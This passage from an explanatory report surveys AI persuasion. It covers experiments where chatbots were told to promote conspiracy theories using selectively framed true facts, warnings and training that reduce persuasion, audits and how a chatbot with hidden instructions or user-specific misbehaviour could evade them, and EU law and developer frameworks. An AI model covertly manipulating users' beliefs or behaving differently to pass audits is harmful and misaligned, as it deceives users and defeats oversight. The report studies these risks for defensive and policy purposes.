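A rise of nearly 8 points from mostly true claims is still substantial. In the first two experiments, even the quarter of pro-conspiracy conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 10.7 and 11.5 points. The chatbot could pick suggestive facts and leave out the context that explained them, and a fact-checker who examined each claim separately would find little to object to. The vaccine chatbot raised the same problem, but here the conclusion was false.

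Corrections worked well after the first experiment. Participants who had heard the case for a conspiracy learned that the chatbot had probably misled them, then talked to a second chatbot that rebutted the first one's false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. But the second chatbot had the full transcript and began within minutes. People misled by a covert operator seldom get such a fast or specific correction, and the experiment did not test whether a later one would work as well.

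GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, mostly refused to promote conspiracies. It tried to do so in 21.4 per cent of conversations, compared with 88 to 97 per cent for the other three models, and argued against the theory in 62.5 per cent. Belief fell by 14.0 points among the people it was instructed to persuade. A developer can therefore build a leading model that resists such instructions, but this does not protect people from an operator who uses a different model.

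### Labels, warnings and training

Labelling a message as AI-written seems to offer little protection. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in which such labels did not reliably reduce a message's influence. This makes sense if people judge the arguments rather than the author.

A warning about the chatbot's purpose works better. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Before a political conversation with a chatbot, some participants read a few sentences explaining that people can instruct language models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. The warning cut the change in attitudes by 48 per cent (plausible range 37 to 59 per cent). Also telling people which side the chatbot would argue for had no significant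 additional effect.

The size of the reduction depends on how the results are combined. When Orchinik and Rand averaged points instead of percentages, the warning reduced the average change of 8.4 points by 2.1, which is closer to a quarter than a half. The warning may also have made some people less willing to give the answer the chatbot argued for, without changing what they believed.

General trust in AI did not fall significantly, so the warning did not simply turn people against chatbots. However, Orchinik and Rand tested only contested political questions. A warning that also halved the effect of a truthful vaccine chatbot would do harm as well as good, and they call for research on this.

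Fan and colleagues tested a longer form of training on 274 Americans. One group played a language model going through its own training, including examples of how it learns to persuade, while a control group watched a video on the history of AI. Everyone then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, asked for money for no stated cause or recommended a hotel. The role-play lowered the odds of being persuaded by 42 per cent. If half of the control group said yes, about 37 per cent of the role-play group would. The plausible range for the reduction in odds is 4 to 65 per cent, so the true benefit could be tiny.

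The trained group was less likely to agree in all three situations, including the donation to charity. Among those who paid, trained participants gave more to the charity than the control group did, and less to the chatbot with no cause. This might mean they had become more discerning, but the groups who paid were small and no longer random.

Both interventions rely on people becoming suspicious, and suspicion seems to matter. In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, and users in the basic income field experiment rated the hidden persuader as slightly more biased. But optimising for belief change will also select for messages that look neutral, if looking neutral makes them more persuasive. The chatbots that promoted conspiracies already looked no more biased than the ones that refuted them.

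### Outside audits

An auditor can put the same questions to several chatbots, or to one chatbot from many accounts, and compare the answers without relying on users' suspicions. The fourth conspiracy experiment was in effect an audit of this kind, and it found a large difference between GPT-5.2 and its competitors that no single conversation would have revealed.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that the six models it compared shifted opinion in 82 to 99 per cent of attempts. It treats a significant shift as a sign of both persuasion and manipulation, so a model could get a high score by giving good reasons.

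It is harder to detect hidden instructions in a chatbot than to test whether it will follow open ones. In the field experiment, the chatbot brought up basic income in 3.4 per cent of live conversations. An auditor imitating ordinary users would need about 87 conversations for a 95 per cent chance of seeing this at least once. When the opening messages suited the subject, the rate was at least 23 per cent, so 12 conversations would be enough, but the auditor would have to guess the subject first. They would also need to compare the results with those of a chatbot without the instructions, because it would sometimes mention basic income too.

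A chatbot that misbehaves only with certain users could pass such an audit, and so could one that relies on months of remembered conversations. Auditors would do better if they could also inspect the chatbot's instructions and training reward, but they would need the operator's cooperation or the legal power to demand them.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative uses of AI since 2 February 2025. Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes the main wording of Article 5(1)(a). In outline, the ban applies if:

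- an AI system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
- the aim or the effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by impairing their ability to make an informed decision;
- they take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken;
- this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

A companion rule covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. Breaches can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of annual worldwide turnover, according to eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*.

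The European Commission's non-binding guidelines do not require intent to deceive, only that the system use manipulative techniques, according to DLA Piper's (2025) summary. Otherwise, an operator could blame the software when a feedback loop discovers a deceptive message by itself. The guidelines also exempt "lawful persuasion", which may appeal to emotion as well as reason but must explain the system's objectives and how it works.

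The vaccine chatbot would probably be lawful if it told people that its purpose was to encourage vaccination. The tested advertisement would be lawful too. The bot with tailored falsehoods might also escape the ban, because the ban requires a distorted decision and significant harm, not just a false belief. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm. A voter who changes sides because of a lie fits this list less easily than a parent who refuses a vaccine or a saver who loses their money, although the guidelines also consider an operation's scale.

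### Political advertising and the code of practice

The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, requires political advertisements to carry a label and say who paid for them. Online, advertisers may use personal data to target people only with their explicit consent, and may not profile them by sensitive traits such as political opinions or ethnicity. These targeting rules make it harder to send each group the message that worked best on it. But a campaign can still test messages on a paid survey panel and show everyone the one that worked best, and operators who hide their identity are unlikely to add the label.

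A voluntary EU code of practice for general-purpose AI names four large-scale risks that developers of the most capable models should assess and reduce: harmful manipulation, weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. Both the code and the EU's AI Act define manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes. Akbulut and colleagues argue that tests before release also need to examine the process, because developers can then observe what a model does but not what harm will follow. They also found that a model's tactics don't reliably predict whether it succeeds, so developers have to measure both.

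### Developers' own rules

AI developers disagree on whether persuasion belongs among the most serious risks. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025 and included results from Akbulut and colleagues' experiments in its safety report on Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk when it revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, and left it to other measures, such as rules against using its models for political campaigning. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 set no threshold for persuasion because the company considered the capability not yet well enough understood.

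A company can enforce usage rules only on models it controls, not on an open model that someone runs on their own computers with their own reward model to choose its replies. Tests before release would also miss the gain in persuasiveness, because that gain comes from feedback collected afterwards.

| Rule | Part of the loop it reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act ban | Deceptive or manipulative messages | False beliefs that lead to no significant harm |
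| Political advertising rules | Choice of audience, and disclosure of the sponsor | Testing on survey panels, and operators who hide |
| Code of practice | The model that writes the messages | Developers who do not sign, and training by others after release |
| Developers' frameworks | The model and its permitted uses | Open models, and loops built around a model |

None of these rules directly limits the use of measured belief as a training label. The closest is a provision of the AI Act that requires developers of general-purpose models to document what each model is designed to optimise for and to show this to regulators on request. A company that trained its own chatbot on belief change would have to record this, but the requirement probably wouldn't apply to a campaign that used a reward model to choose among drafts from another company's model, because the campaign would not have changed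 that model.
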